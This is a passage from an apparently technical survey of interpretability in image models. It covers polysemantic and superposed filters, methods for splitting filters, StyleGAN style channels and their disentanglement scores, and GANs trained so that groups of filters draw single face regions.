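When only one of the three features is present, it is recovered perfectly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. This sharing arrangement is therefore useful only if the features seldom occur together. Hats and glasses might qualify, but age and pose are poor candidates because every face has both.

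Both filters here are polysemantic. The filter for the first coordinate responds to all three features, and the other responds to smiles and glasses. Directions don't isolate the features either. Changing only the smile product would require a step perpendicular to both the glasses and hat directions, and the only such step in a plane is zero. Adding the smile direction to a face with glasses halves the glasses signal. The projection that separates correlated attributes in a latent space fails here because the plane has too few dimensions.

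A filter can also be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer with two filters uses the direction (1, 1)/√2 for smiles and (1, −1)/√2 for glasses, both filters respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so they separate the features completely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) lists other causes, including noise during training that favours redundant copies. So we can't tell from a polysemantic filter whether good directions exist.

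They also propose a way to estimate the number of features per neuron. A sparse autoencoder first estimates the features, and $p_i$ is the share of total activation that feature i accounts for. The measure for N neurons is

$$\psi = \frac{e^{H(p)}}{N}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Five equally active features in two neurons give ψ = 2.5. In toy models with known features, the estimate correlated with the true value at 0.94. In a real network, the estimate depends on whether the autoencoder has found the right features.

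Some features may be better left sharing dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only because it saves space from features that share them because they are related, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. Splitting such a circle into separate units would discard the order of the days.

### Splitting a polysemantic filter

If a filter responds to two concepts, each response may come from different filters in the previous layer. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use this difference to split the filter. Their example is a filter in ResNet-50, a deep classifier, that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

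For each class, they measured how much every filter in the previous layer contributed to this one. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, below their limit of 0.5 for treating the filter as polysemantic. They then sorted the incoming weights into those mainly relevant to clocks (A), those mainly relevant to cauliflowers (B) and the rest (S). One new filter uses A and S, another uses B and S, and a third uses S alone. Since

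$$(A + S) + (B + S) - S = A + B + S$$

adding the first two outputs and subtracting the third restores the original, and the network's predictions don't change.

Hesse and colleagues applied this to every filter in the layer that met their definition. On average, the new filters had 114% and 125% of the original activation on images of their own concept, and −9% and −21% on images of the other concept. The method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. An image optimised to activate the clock filter still contained traces of cauliflower.

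*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It collects the places where a filter is most active, computes what each filter in the previous layer contributed there, and groups similar patterns of contributions. Each group becomes a subunit. An incoming weight goes to the subunits that clearly depend on it most. If none stands out, the weight is divided equally among all of them, so with three subunits, a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.2 in each. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so together the subunits reproduce the filter exactly. Bağcı and colleagues report that, in several image-recognition models, the subunits were at least as coherent as those from the best existing methods.

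Evidence that a filter's subunits correspond to concepts has to come from what activates each subunit and what happens when someone changes it. An exact sum isn't evidence, because a random division of the weights would also add up to the original filter. The next layer still receives only the sum, so this filter's output alone can't separate the two concepts. But any convolution can be split this way, including those in a generator. If one filter helped draw both hats and beards, a successful split would let someone reduce its contribution to hats without affecting its contribution to beards.

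### The case for filters, directions and groups

Filters have two advantages over other directions. The non-linear function between layers makes them special, which the rotation experiment supports. A layer also has only a few hundred filters, so researchers can examine them all. A good match is more impressive for one of 512 filters than for the best of infinitely many directions, because a search through that many directions is more likely to find something that fits by chance.

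Directions are more general than filters, because a filter is a direction with one non-zero entry. If a layer mixes two concepts by a rotation, as in the smile and glasses example, directions can separate them but filters can't. The rotation argument also implies that there is little reason to prefer single coordinates in Z. But someone has to supply labels or a rule for choosing among the directions.

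A group of filters is the natural choice of unit when a concept comes in several forms. Suppose one filter draws round tables and another draws square ones. Neither filter controls every table, but ablating both removes them all. A direction that raises both in fixed proportions might draw a mixture of the two shapes. Letting the filters vary independently could avoid this, but adding a table would still require choosing a shape. The ablations of 20 filters in *GAN Dissection* support treating groups as units for objects such as trees and people, but they don't show that 20 is the right number.

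## Style channels, which each scale one feature map

A style channel is a coordinate of StyleSpace (S), and most style channels in StyleGAN2 also set how strongly one filter's feature map enters the next layer. Changing one of these therefore both edits a latent code and intervenes on a filter.

### How a style channel acts on a filter

At each layer, StyleGAN2 turns the latent vector w into a style vector

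$$s = Aw + b$$

with a learned matrix A and a learned constant b. In the convolution that follows, channel $s_i$ multiplies every weight that links input map i to an output map, which has the same effect as multiplying the map itself. The layer then rescales the weights for each output map j:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk}, \qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

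Here $w_{ijk}$ is a weight of the convolution, not part of the latent vector, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Karras and colleagues call the second step demodulation. A style can amplify some maps tenfold or more, and demodulation keeps the amplification from overwhelming later layers.

Input map i is normally the output of filter i in the previous layer. Setting $s_i$ to zero removes that filter's output from the convolution, much like the ablations in *GAN Dissection*. But a style channel scales the whole map by the same factor, so it can't remove trees from only one corner of a picture.

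Because of demodulation, only the ratios between a layer's channels matter, so doubling all of them has practically no effect. Changing one channel also changes how much the other input maps contribute. Suppose an output map draws on two input maps with equal weights and both channels are 1. After demodulation, each weight is 0.71. Raising the first channel to 3 changes the weights to 0.95 and 0.32, so the second map contributes less than half as much as before, even though its channel is still 1.

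*Towards Disentangling Latent Space for Unsupervised Semantic Face Editing* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) argues that this side effect, where raising one channel weakens the others, may prevent good disentanglement. But the effect should usually be small. With 512 equally weighted inputs, tripling one channel reduces the contribution of each of the others by 0.8%, and raising it tenfold reduces them by 8.5%. Liu and colleagues trained a generator without this side effect, in which each style entry scales its own fixed component of the weight matrix. Even in this generator, they expected an attribute to depend on several entries across different layers.

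### Why a step in W changes many channels

Stacking the matrices of all the layers gives a single A with 9,088 rows and 512 columns. A step d in W changes the style vector by

$$A(w + d) + b - (Aw + b) = Ad$$

A small case shows what this rules out. Suppose there are two latent coordinates and three style channels, with b = 0 and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Ad = \begin{pmatrix} d_1 \\ d_1 + d_2 \\ d_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

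To change the first channel alone, a step would need $d_1 + d_2 = 0$ and $d_2 = 0$. Then $d_1$ is also 0 and nothing changes. The other two channels can't change alone either, because every style vector from W satisfies $s_2 = s_1 + s_3$.

For example, w = (1, 2) gives the styles (1, 3, 2). Raising the first channel by 1 gives (2, 3, 2), which no w can produce. The closest style vector that any w can produce is (1.67, 3.33, 1.67), which raises the first channel by 0.67 instead of 1 and changes each of the other two by 0.33.

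W+ is less restricted than W because each layer has its own w. At the first convolution of each resolution, the 512 numbers in w set at most 512 channels, so if A has full rank there, a step in W+ can change one channel alone. Such a step generally changes many coordinates of W+ at once. Changing a single coordinate usually changes every channel in its layer, which is Wu and colleagues' explanation for why individual coordinates of W+ are entangled.

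The age direction that Shen and colleagues found in W also adds glasses. If separate channels in S control wrinkles and glasses, an editor can change the wrinkles without changing the glasses. However, a single-channel edit usually produces a style outside the set the generator received in training. Training does include some images made from two w vectors, one for the earlier layers and one for the later ones, but this doesn't cover arbitrary changes to one channel. The GAN loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the edited image will look realistic.

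### Disentanglement scores for Z, W and S

Wu and colleagues compared the latent spaces by computing the three DCI scores on StyleGAN2's face model. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with 40 attribute classifiers, and kept the 31 attributes present in more than 5% but less than 95% of faces. For each attribute, they took the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest, then trained the probe on half of these faces and tested it on the other half.

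*Third Time's the Charm?* (Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on StyleGAN3, a later generator whose S has 9,894 dimensions. It used one model trained on centred, upright ("aligned") faces and one trained on faces in varying positions.

| Generator | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| StyleGAN2 | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
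| StyleGAN2 | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | Z | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | W | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, aligned | S | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | Z | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | W | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

S has the highest scores in all three generators. The gap between W and S in disentanglement is even larger in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2. Alaluf and colleagues found that making a face look angry in W+ often changed the background too, while edits along directions in S preserved the background much better.

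Wu and colleagues compared W+ with S in a separate experiment, because a random point in W+ combines 18 unrelated w vectors and gives less natural faces. With 25 attributes, disentanglement was 0.54 for W+ and 0.63 for S. S scored 0.75 in the main test, which shows how much the scores depend on the images and attributes.

In ordinary sampling, every style channel is a linear function of w, so S contains no information that W lacks. The two spaces differ in how they arrange that information. But the probe also has 9,088 components to choose from in S, compared with 512 in W, and some of them could match an attribute by chance. Scoring 9,088 random mixtures of the coordinates of w would show how much of S's advantage comes from having more components. DCI also measures only prediction, so the stronger evidence for S comes from experiments that change its channels.

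### Channels that affect one region

For each channel, Wu and colleagues computed a gradient map, which shows how strongly a small change in the channel affects each part of the image. A segmentation network marked regions such as hair and mouth. They thresholded the gradient map so that its mask G had the same area as the region M, and computed the overlap

$$\frac{|G \cap M|}{|M|^2}$$

Squaring the area favours small regions. A mask that covers 6 of a region's 10 cells gives an overlap of 0.06, while one that covers 150 of 200 cells gives only 0.004. A channel counts as locally active if the same region has the highest overlap in most of 1,000 images and the next most frequent region does so at most half as often. The IoU test in *GAN Dissection* measures where a filter is active, whereas this test measures where the picture would change, which makes it a causal test, though only for small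 changes.

| Model | Locally active channels | Channels tested | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 1024×1024 | 1,871 | 6,048 | 30.9% | Clothes (34.9%), hair (21%) |
| Bedrooms, 128×128 | 421 | 5,376 | 7.8% | Bed (27.6%) |
| Cars, 512×384 | 913 | 5,952 | 15.3% | Windows (33.1%), wheels (27.3%) |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers. None of the 3,040 tRGB channels in the face model had a local effect. Changing them altered colours over large areas but left shapes unchanged. The shares for the three models aren't directly comparable, because the images differ in resolution and a different network segmented the faces.

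Some channels have very specific effects, such as four ear channels that separately control the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. Not all local effects are meaningful, though. Wu and colleagues examined the most localised channels for nine regions of the face images and judged for themselves which were meaningful. Their counts add up to 37 of 45 channels (82%) among the top five for each region, but only 103 of 180 (57%) among the top 20. Some of the channels counted also have similar effects, such as several that control lip size. The figure of 1,871 therefore overstates the number of separate, nameable controls.

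### Channels for a named attribute

Wu and colleagues also searched for channels that control a chosen attribute. They collected example images that have it, such as faces with grey hair, and expressed each channel's value as a number of standard deviations from its average over all generated faces. They then ranked the channels by

$$\theta = \frac{|\text{mean deviation over the examples}|}{\text{standard deviation of those deviations}}$$

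A channel that is 2 standard deviations above average in the examples scores 4 if its spread among them is 0.5, but 1 if the spread is 2. This ranking depends on correlation, so grey-haired examples could also give high scores to channels for wrinkles or glasses. The researchers therefore changed each of the top 30 channels and looked at the result.

The classifiers covered 40 attributes, of which 14 were set aside because they were rare, subjective or hard to define by examples. With 1,000 examples per attribute, the search found at least one channel that controlled the attribute for 16 of the remaining 26. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel controlled the attribute. The search still worked well with far fewer examples for sideburns, smiles and grey hair. With 20 examples and only channels active in the right region, the top five included a working channel more than 92% of the time.

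Eyeglasses had four such channels, all at the 8×8 resolution, which agrees with the style-mixing experiment in the first StyleGAN paper. Bangs had eight channels, each for a different hairstyle, while grey hair had one.

Some of the 16 attributes lack a clean, separate control. Black hair and blond hair share a channel, the hat channel changes the size of a hat, and Wu and colleagues describe the earring channel as entangled with gender.

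No single channel was found for "young". Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have their own channels, so making a face older means changing several at once. This may be because "young" describes several visible properties, not because the generator is flawed. Someone can age a face without adding glasses by changing only the other channels.

The search may have missed channels for some of the ten attributes where it found none. It found nothing for arched or bushy eyebrows, although the search for locally active channels had found a control for each. Such searches also depend on someone looking at the results. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) reports single channels for opening the mouth, eye direction and eye size in a generator for monkey faces, all found by manual inspection.

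### Attribute Dependency

To compare edits from different methods, Wu and colleagues used Attribute Dependency (AD), their measure of an edit's side effects on other attributes. Let $l_i$ be a classifier's raw score for attribute i, before its conversion to a probability, and $\sigma(l_i)$ the standard deviation of that score over many generated images. For a target attribute t and k other attributes,

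$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \ne t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right], \qquad \text{max-AD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \ne t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

The published formulas omit the absolute value bars, but without them increases and decreases would cancel in the mean. If an edit changes three other attributes by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations, its mean-AD is 0.3 and its max-AD is 0.6. Lower values are better.

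Wu and colleagues adjusted the strength of every edit until the target's score had changed by the same amount, up to one standard deviation, because a weak edit would otherwise score well by changing little. They compared their single channels with directions from InterFaceGAN and GANSpace on the same 3,000 images. The single channels had lower mean-AD and max-AD for all three attributes tested (gender, grey hair and lipstick) at every edit strength. They also changed the person's identity less, as measured by a face recognition network. In the example images, InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit added wrinkles, and GANSpace's edit aged the face.

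This is good evidence that single channels can make cleaner edits than directions in W, but each of the three attributes has a single channel that controls it. The comparison doesn't show how well S would work for "young", which would first require choosing a combination of channels.

Errors in the classifiers also affect AD. Wu and colleagues found that the lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man, and the grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman, so they used changes in the scores instead of yes-or-no answers. But if an age classifier relies partly on hair colour, turning only the hair grey will still raise its score, and AD will record a side effect that isn't in the face. Even changing only the noise inputs shifted the scores slightly, so the researchers measured this shift as a baseline.

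### Real photographs in W, W+ and S

Editing a real photograph requires inversion, which means finding a latent code that reproduces it. To find a code in W, Karras and colleagues start from the average of 10,000 w vectors and adjust w over 1,000 steps to make the generated image resemble the photograph. They also adjust the noise inputs, with a penalty to discourage storing parts of the picture in them.

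Wu and colleagues adapted this method to all three spaces. Reconstruction was most accurate in S, then W+, then W. When they applied the same edits to the resulting codes, the images looked most natural in W, then W+, and least natural in S, where they had obvious artifacts. A code in S can match the photograph through a combination of styles unlike any in training, so edits to it may fail.

S reproduces photographs more closely than W+ even though it has fewer dimensions (9,088 against 9,216). The layer sizes suggest why. In the later layers, 512 numbers control far fewer than 512 channels, so many of the numbers are redundant. At resolutions from 8×8 to 64×64, one 512-number w vector sets 1,024 channels. Across all layers, W+ can reach at most 7,040 dimensions of S.

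As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder to predict a code in S from a photograph, then refined the code for only 50 steps instead of a few thousand. In their examples, the reconstructions were good and the edits had no artifacts. They think the encoder keeps the code close to those of generated images. The problem therefore comes from where unrestricted optimisation ends up in S, and starting from a better code can largely avoid it.

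### Keeping edits within the usual range

Edits can also push style channels too far from their usual values. In *Generative Fields*, He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025) trained a network to change style channels so that a generated face takes on the pose and expression of another. Training became unstable. They attribute this to the landmark detector used to score the results, which could find eyes and mouths even in badly drawn faces and so did not penalize them. They added a penalty on each channel's distance from its mean, relative to its usual spread. This improved the FID from 8.52 to 4.48 but made pose and expression less accurate.

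That penalty treats the channels as independent, so in the example above it could keep all three near their usual values but couldn't enforce $s_2 = s_1 + s_3$. Avoiding extreme values evidently helps even if their combination remains unusual.

The same study found that the edits used few channels. The researchers applied ten poses and expressions to one face and listed the 50 channels that changed most in each edit. The ten lists together contained only 94 of the model's 4,928 channels. An edit's effect also depends on which layers it changes. A change at one point of an early feature map can affect an area larger than a face, while the same change in a late layer affects a patch about 11 pixels wide. Restricting edits to the first three convolutions controlled pose best but expression poorly, and restricting them to later layers tore the face.

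*LatentSwap3D* (Simsar, Tonioni and colleagues, 2022) keeps channels in range by copying values from another generated image. It trains a random forest to predict an attribute from the style channels, ranks the channels by how often the forest uses them, and replaces the values of the top K with those from a similar image that has the attribute. It chooses the largest K that keeps the change in identity below a limit.

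The method is mainly for GANs that generate 3D scenes. In some of these, a style channel shifts the phase of a sine wave, so raising it steadily can reverse its effect, and a shift of 2π does nothing. A straight direction therefore suits such a channel poorly, whereas a copied value is one the generator already uses. The combination of old and copied values can still be one the generator has not used before.

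### Finding channels without example images

Wu and colleagues need example images with an attribute to find its channels, but *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (Simsar, Kocasari and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that doesn't. The method raises and lowers each channel in 128 generated images, records where the images change, and groups channels with similar effects. For large models such as the face generator, it does this layer by layer and then uses a segmentation network to combine groups that change the same region.

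The method then selects a varied set of channels. Each channel has a reward for the size of its visible effect, and each group adds log(1 + the sum of its selected rewards) to a diversity term. If a group's only selected channel has reward 5, adding another with reward 4 from that group raises the term by log 10 − log 6 ≈ 0.51. Adding one with reward 3 from an unused group raises it by log 4 ≈ 1.39, so the method favors the new group. A second term rewards channels that resemble many others. Without the diversity term, the top 25 channels for faces covered only two regions, so many channels have overlapping effects.

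In a study with 25 participants, the top ten channels scored 4.32 out of 5 for disentanglement, compared with 2.91 for SeFa and 2.46 for GANSpace. They also scored higher for meaningfulness, at 4.20 compared with 3.26 for SeFa and 3.45 for GANSpace. GANSpace's best edits often restrict a component to a few layers, so its ten leading components may not represent its best results. The participants also judged edited pictures by eye, so they could have missed small side effects. The method selects only single channels. Edits such as ageing need combinations of channels, and Simsar and colleagues leave the search for those to future work.

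## Filters trained to carry one visual concept each

The useful style channels in StyleGAN2 and the object filters in *GAN Dissection* are by-products of ordinary training, so researchers have to search for them. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2022) instead adds a term to the training loss that pushes each filter in a layer of the generator towards a single visual concept, which is an image region with a stable meaning, such as a mouth or hair. The method grew out of work on image classifiers. By 2018, according to the survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, only a few studies had tried to make a network's middle layers interpretable during training.

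### One animal part per filter

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each filter near the top of a classifier to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. Their method needs no labels for the parts. It compares each feature map with templates that describe how the map should look if the part is at a given place. For a map of n×n cells there are n² such templates, and the template for location μ has the value

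$$T_\mu(p) = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{4\, d(p,\mu)}{n},\ -1\right)$$

at cell p. Here d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from p to μ, and τ is a small positive constant. One further template equals −τ everywhere and describes the ideal map for images of other animals.

When the network processes an image, it finds the cell where the filter is most active, multiplies the map by the template for that cell and sets negative results to zero. On a 14×14 map, the template is positive only within three steps of its centre, so activity outside this diamond of 25 cells, out of 196, does not reach the next layer.

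The loss for a filter is the negative mutual information between its maps X and the templates T:

$$\text{Loss} = -I(X;T)$$

Apart from a constant, the loss is the sum of two uncertainties that remain after seeing the filter's map: whether the image shows the filter's animal, and where in the map the part is. The filter's animal is the one whose images activate it most. A filter with a low loss is active in one place on one kind of animal.

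Zhang and colleagues measured how often each filter overlapped its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2. The average rose from 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet and from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16, a deeper classifier. Some of this gain may come directly from the templates, since the team measured the maps after masking and an ordinary network has no mask. The distance from a map's most active cell to a landmark such as the head also varied less from image to image, with an average spread of 8.5% of the image diagonal in VGG-16 instead of 14.4%. Masking doesn't affect this measure directly, because it leaves the most active cell in place.

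With these filters, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% at distinguishing one kind of animal from everything else, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% at classifying six kinds of animals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training made the later learning easier. The filters mostly responded to heads and not to much of the rest of the animal.

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues aim for a coarser match, between filters and whole classes. This approach calls for caution because rewarding class selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in experiments by Leavitt and Morcos.

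### Groups of filters

A diamond-shaped template suits an eye or a head, but not the sky. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, a different team from the one behind InterFaceGAN, therefore dropped the templates. They also started from the finding by Fong and Vedaldi that several filters often represent a concept together, and trained groups of filters instead of isolated ones. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between the feature maps of filters i and j over many images, and $s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} + 1$ their similarity, which lies between 0 and 2. For groups $A_1$ to $A_K$, the loss is

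$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{sum of } s_{ij} \text{ with } i \text{ and } j \text{ both in } A_k}{\text{sum of } s_{ij} \text{ with } i \text{ in } A_k \text{ and } j \text{ any filter}}$$

Suppose there are four filters in two groups of two. If filters in the same group correlate perfectly and filters in different groups are uncorrelated, each fraction is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. If all four filters are identical, each fraction is 8/16 = 0.5. The loss therefore favours filters that are similar within a group and different across groups.

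Training alternates between updating the network's weights with the groups fixed and regrouping the filters with the weights fixed. The regrouping uses spectral clustering, a standard method that minimises the same quantity.

Shen and colleagues evaluated each filter by measuring how much of its active area fell in each of a few labelled areas, such as the head, torso, legs, tail and background. The entropy of this distribution is low when most of the active area falls in one labelled area. When filters covered the same share of the image, the grouped filters were more consistent than those of an ordinary classifier or one trained with templates. The ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than feature maps shuffled at random between images.

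That last result can be reconciled with *Network Dissection*, which found that ordinary filters matched far more concepts than random mixtures did. *Network Dissection* counted the concepts that had at least one good filter, whereas the entropy here is an average over all filters, so a minority of good filters can match many concepts and barely change the average. The labelled areas here are also coarse, with only three to five per type of image.

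With groups, VGG-16's accuracy on the single-animal task fell from 98.7% to 97.1%, a smaller drop than with templates. On the six-animal task, it fell from 89.7% to 87.5%, whereas templates had raised it.

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, fix the groups before training starts. They convert each feature map into values ψ between 0 and 1 that indicate how active the filter is at each cell, and penalise the distance between filters in the same group:

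$$\text{distance}(\psi_1, \psi_2) = \frac{2\,\|\psi_1 - \psi_2\|}{\|\psi_1\| + \|\psi_2\| + \|\psi_1 - \psi_2\|}$$

The bars stand for the sum of absolute values over all cells. If two filters are fully active on 10 and 8 cells and share 6 of them, they differ on 6 cells, and the distance is 12/24 = 0.5. This equals 1 minus their IoU, and the formula extends the IoU to partial activity. Another term keeps each filter's activity close to its own centre. A third penalises the size of each group's weights so that unneeded groups can shrink.

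In a controlled test, each image contained two coloured shapes, and the network was trained only to detect whether one of them was a square. There were 15 possible concepts: three colours, three shapes and nine combinations. The second layer's filters matched 10 of them after ordinary training and 14 with all three additions. The labels didn't include colour, so the additions helped the network separate properties that the task didn't require.

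The results on photographs were less clear. For AlexNet trained to recognise types of places, the number of matched concepts, summed over five layers, rose from 130 to 185. With the penalty on group weights alone, the total was 173, so the two terms for where filters are active added only 12 of the 55 extra matches. On ImageNet, the total rose from 136 to 141. Varshneya and colleagues report accuracy drops of 1.2 percentage points for both networks trained on ImageNet, although they also say that accuracy fell by less than one point in every case.

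### How an interpretable GAN sorts its filters

Li and colleagues take a trained GAN, choose one generator layer with 32×32 feature maps, and fine-tune the network so that each group of filters in that layer draws one region. As in the compositional classifier, training alternates between sorting the filters into groups and updating the weights, but the sorting method is different.

Let $f_{ij}$ be the feature map of filter j for image i, written as a list of 1,024 numbers. The method describes all the filters with a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made up of several Gaussian clouds. There is one cloud for each of the C groups:

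$$P(\text{maps of filter } j) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(f_{ij};\ \mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I\big)$$

$p_c$ is the expected share of filters in group c, $\mu_c$ is the group's typical feature map, and $\sigma_c$ measures how far individual maps deviate from it. The program fits these values to N generated images and assigns each filter to its most probable group.

### How the score changes the filters

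The next part is an energy-based model, which gives every set of feature maps a score g and treats a higher score as a higher probability. For one image, let $f_{jk}$ be the value of filter j at cell k, and $m_{ck}$ the average value of group c at the same cell. Then

$$g = \sum_{j}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} a_{jck}\, f_{jk}\, m_{ck}, \qquad P(\text{maps}) = \frac{e^{g} P_0(z)}{Z}$$

where the weights $a_{jck}$ start at zero and change during training, $P_0$ is a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An interpretability loss acts on the weights:

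$$L_{\text{interp}} = -\sum_{c\,=\,\text{own group of } j} a_{jck} \;+\; \frac{2}{3} \sum_{c\,\neq\,\text{own group of } j} a_{jck}$$

Lowering this loss makes a filter's weights positive for its own group and negative for all the others. The loss contains no feature maps, so it affects the pictures only indirectly, by changing which maps score highly. The generator then trains to produce those maps.

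Suppose a filter belongs to the mouth group, with a weight of 0.5 for that group and −0.5 for the hair group. At a cell on the mouth, the filter has the value 2, the mouth group averages 3 and the hair group 0, which adds 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 to the score. At a cell in the hair, the filter has the value 1, the hair group averages 4 and the mouth group is close to 0, which adds about −0.5 × 1 × 4 = −2. If the filter stops being active in the hair, the score for these two cells rises from about 1 to 3. Training raises this score, so the filter becomes more active where its own group is active and less active where other groups are.

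Both GANs train on the sum

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \sum_j P(\text{group of } j \mid \text{maps of } j) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{real}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{interp}}$$

in which $L_{\text{real}}$ is the average of −log P over generated images. Li and colleagues call this the realism term, because forcing filters into groups can spoil the pictures. But the formula contains only feature maps that the generator itself produces. It rewards maps that are probable under the energy-based model, and only the discriminator compares the results with photographs.

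Computing Z is infeasible, so training the weights $a_{jck}$ requires an approximation. The program moves latent vectors in small, partly random steps towards higher probability, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. It then adjusts the weights so that maps from ordinary latent vectors score higher and maps from the moved vectors score lower.

Training takes one step on the added terms after every 50 ordinary steps in BigGAN and every 100 in StyleGAN. The weight $\lambda_3$ starts at 0.03 and falls to 0.000003, so that interpretability dominates early and image quality later. In StyleGAN, Li and colleagues also inserted a function after the chosen layer to set negative activations to zero. Without it, the product of two negative activations would be positive and would count as joint activity in the score.

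### Swapping mouths, eyes and chins

The experiments used two GANs trained on face images, the first StyleGAN on CelebA-HQ at 128×128 pixels and BigGAN on FFHQ at 64×64. With C set to 24, the layer's 512 filters covered 11 visual concepts, so several groups must have shared a concept. Using more groups produced more detailed concepts.

To edit an image, Li and colleagues generated two faces, swapped the feature maps for one concept between them and ran the remaining layers as usual. If the mouth filters affect only the mouth, the faces should exchange mouths and otherwise stay the same.

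In a user study, ten volunteers looked at an original face and its edited version, and chose which of four images had supplied the new part. The study used 200 pairs of faces for each of three parts. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The comparison methods were Editing in Style and Feature Collaging, two earlier ways to transplant parts between images.

The team also measured how well each edit stayed in place. For 100 generated images, they outlined the part by hand and computed the average squared change in pixel colour outside and inside the outline. The locality ratio is

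$$\text{locality ratio} = \frac{\text{average squared change per pixel outside the part}}{\text{average squared change per pixel inside the part}}$$

Lower values are better, and a value of 1 means that an average pixel elsewhere changed as much as one in the part itself.

| Method | Correct answers: mouth / eyes / chin (%) | Locality ratio: mouth / eyes / chin |
|---|---|---|
| Editing in Style | 37.9 / 34.6 / – | 1.365 / 0.975 / – |
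| Feature Collaging | 56.0 / 45.4 / 46.4 | 0.187 / 0.129 / 0.058 |
| Interpretable StyleGAN | 83.6 / 63.7 / 81.7 | 0.061 / 0.050 / 0.016 |
| Interpretable BigGAN | 89.6 / 82.1 / 92.3 | 0.030 / 0.020 / 0.031 |

The trained filters outperformed both earlier methods on every part and both measures, by statistically significant margins. Each measure also covers a weakness of the other. Painting random colours over the mouth would give a good (low) locality ratio, but the volunteers couldn't have matched the result to its source. Replacing the entire face would make the source easy to recognise but give a poor ratio.

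The ratio can be low even when the total change outside the part is large, because it compares averages per pixel and most of the image is outside. Suppose the mouth covers 2% of the picture. With a ratio of 0.061, the total squared change outside the mouth is 0.061 × 98/2 ≈ 3 times the total inside it. That change may be invisible if it is spread over the whole area, but it could also be concentrated in one small place and easy to see, and the ratio would be the same. The ratio also depends on the pair of faces, since exchanging two very different mouths increases the change inside the outline. Attribute Dependency, which Wu and colleagues used for style channels, would have shown whether a new mouth also made the face look older, but Li and colleagues report no such measure.

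They also swapped whole faces and used a face recognition network to check whether the result matched the source's identity. It matched in 90.3% of 2,000 pairs, compared with 89.2%, 87.4% and 85.5% for three dedicated face-swapping methods. The lead over the best of these is about one standard error if the tests were independent, so it may be due to chance. The interpretable StyleGAN also had an advantage because it had generated all the test images and could swap the feature maps that produced them.

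### The cost in image quality

Li and colleagues write that the new losses reduced realism "a bit", but the FID rose by 46% for StyleGAN and 36% for BigGAN.

| Generator | Ordinary | With interpretable filters | Also with Langevin dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, 128×128 | 12.86 | 18.81 | 19.42 |
| BigGAN, 64×64 | 41.81 | 56.74 | 57.72 |

Part of the rise may come from changes other than the interpretability terms. In StyleGAN, the inserted function removes negative activations that the generator had relied on, and in BigGAN, the discriminator restarted from random weights. The comparison can't separate these effects because it doesn't include a generator with the same changes but without the interpretability terms.

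The last column concerns an attempt by Li and colleagues to repair images by using Langevin dynamics to move a latent vector towards feature maps with a higher probability under the energy-based model. Some distorted faces improved in their examples, but the FID across 50,000 images became slightly worse. They take this as a sign that automatic measures of realism are still unreliable. That is possible, but the model learned only from generated feature maps, so a higher probability doesn't have to mean a more realistic picture.

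### A group, a region and a fixed position

Li and colleagues claim that each *filter* represents a visual concept, but they always swap filters in groups. The 512 filters are divided into 24 groups, with an average of about 21 per group, and training pushes the filters in a group to be active in the same places. They may have become near-duplicates, in which case changing one would have little effect. The pictures of individual feature maps show that single filters match a region. It is still unknown whether a single filter controls anything, and ablating one filter at a time would answer this.

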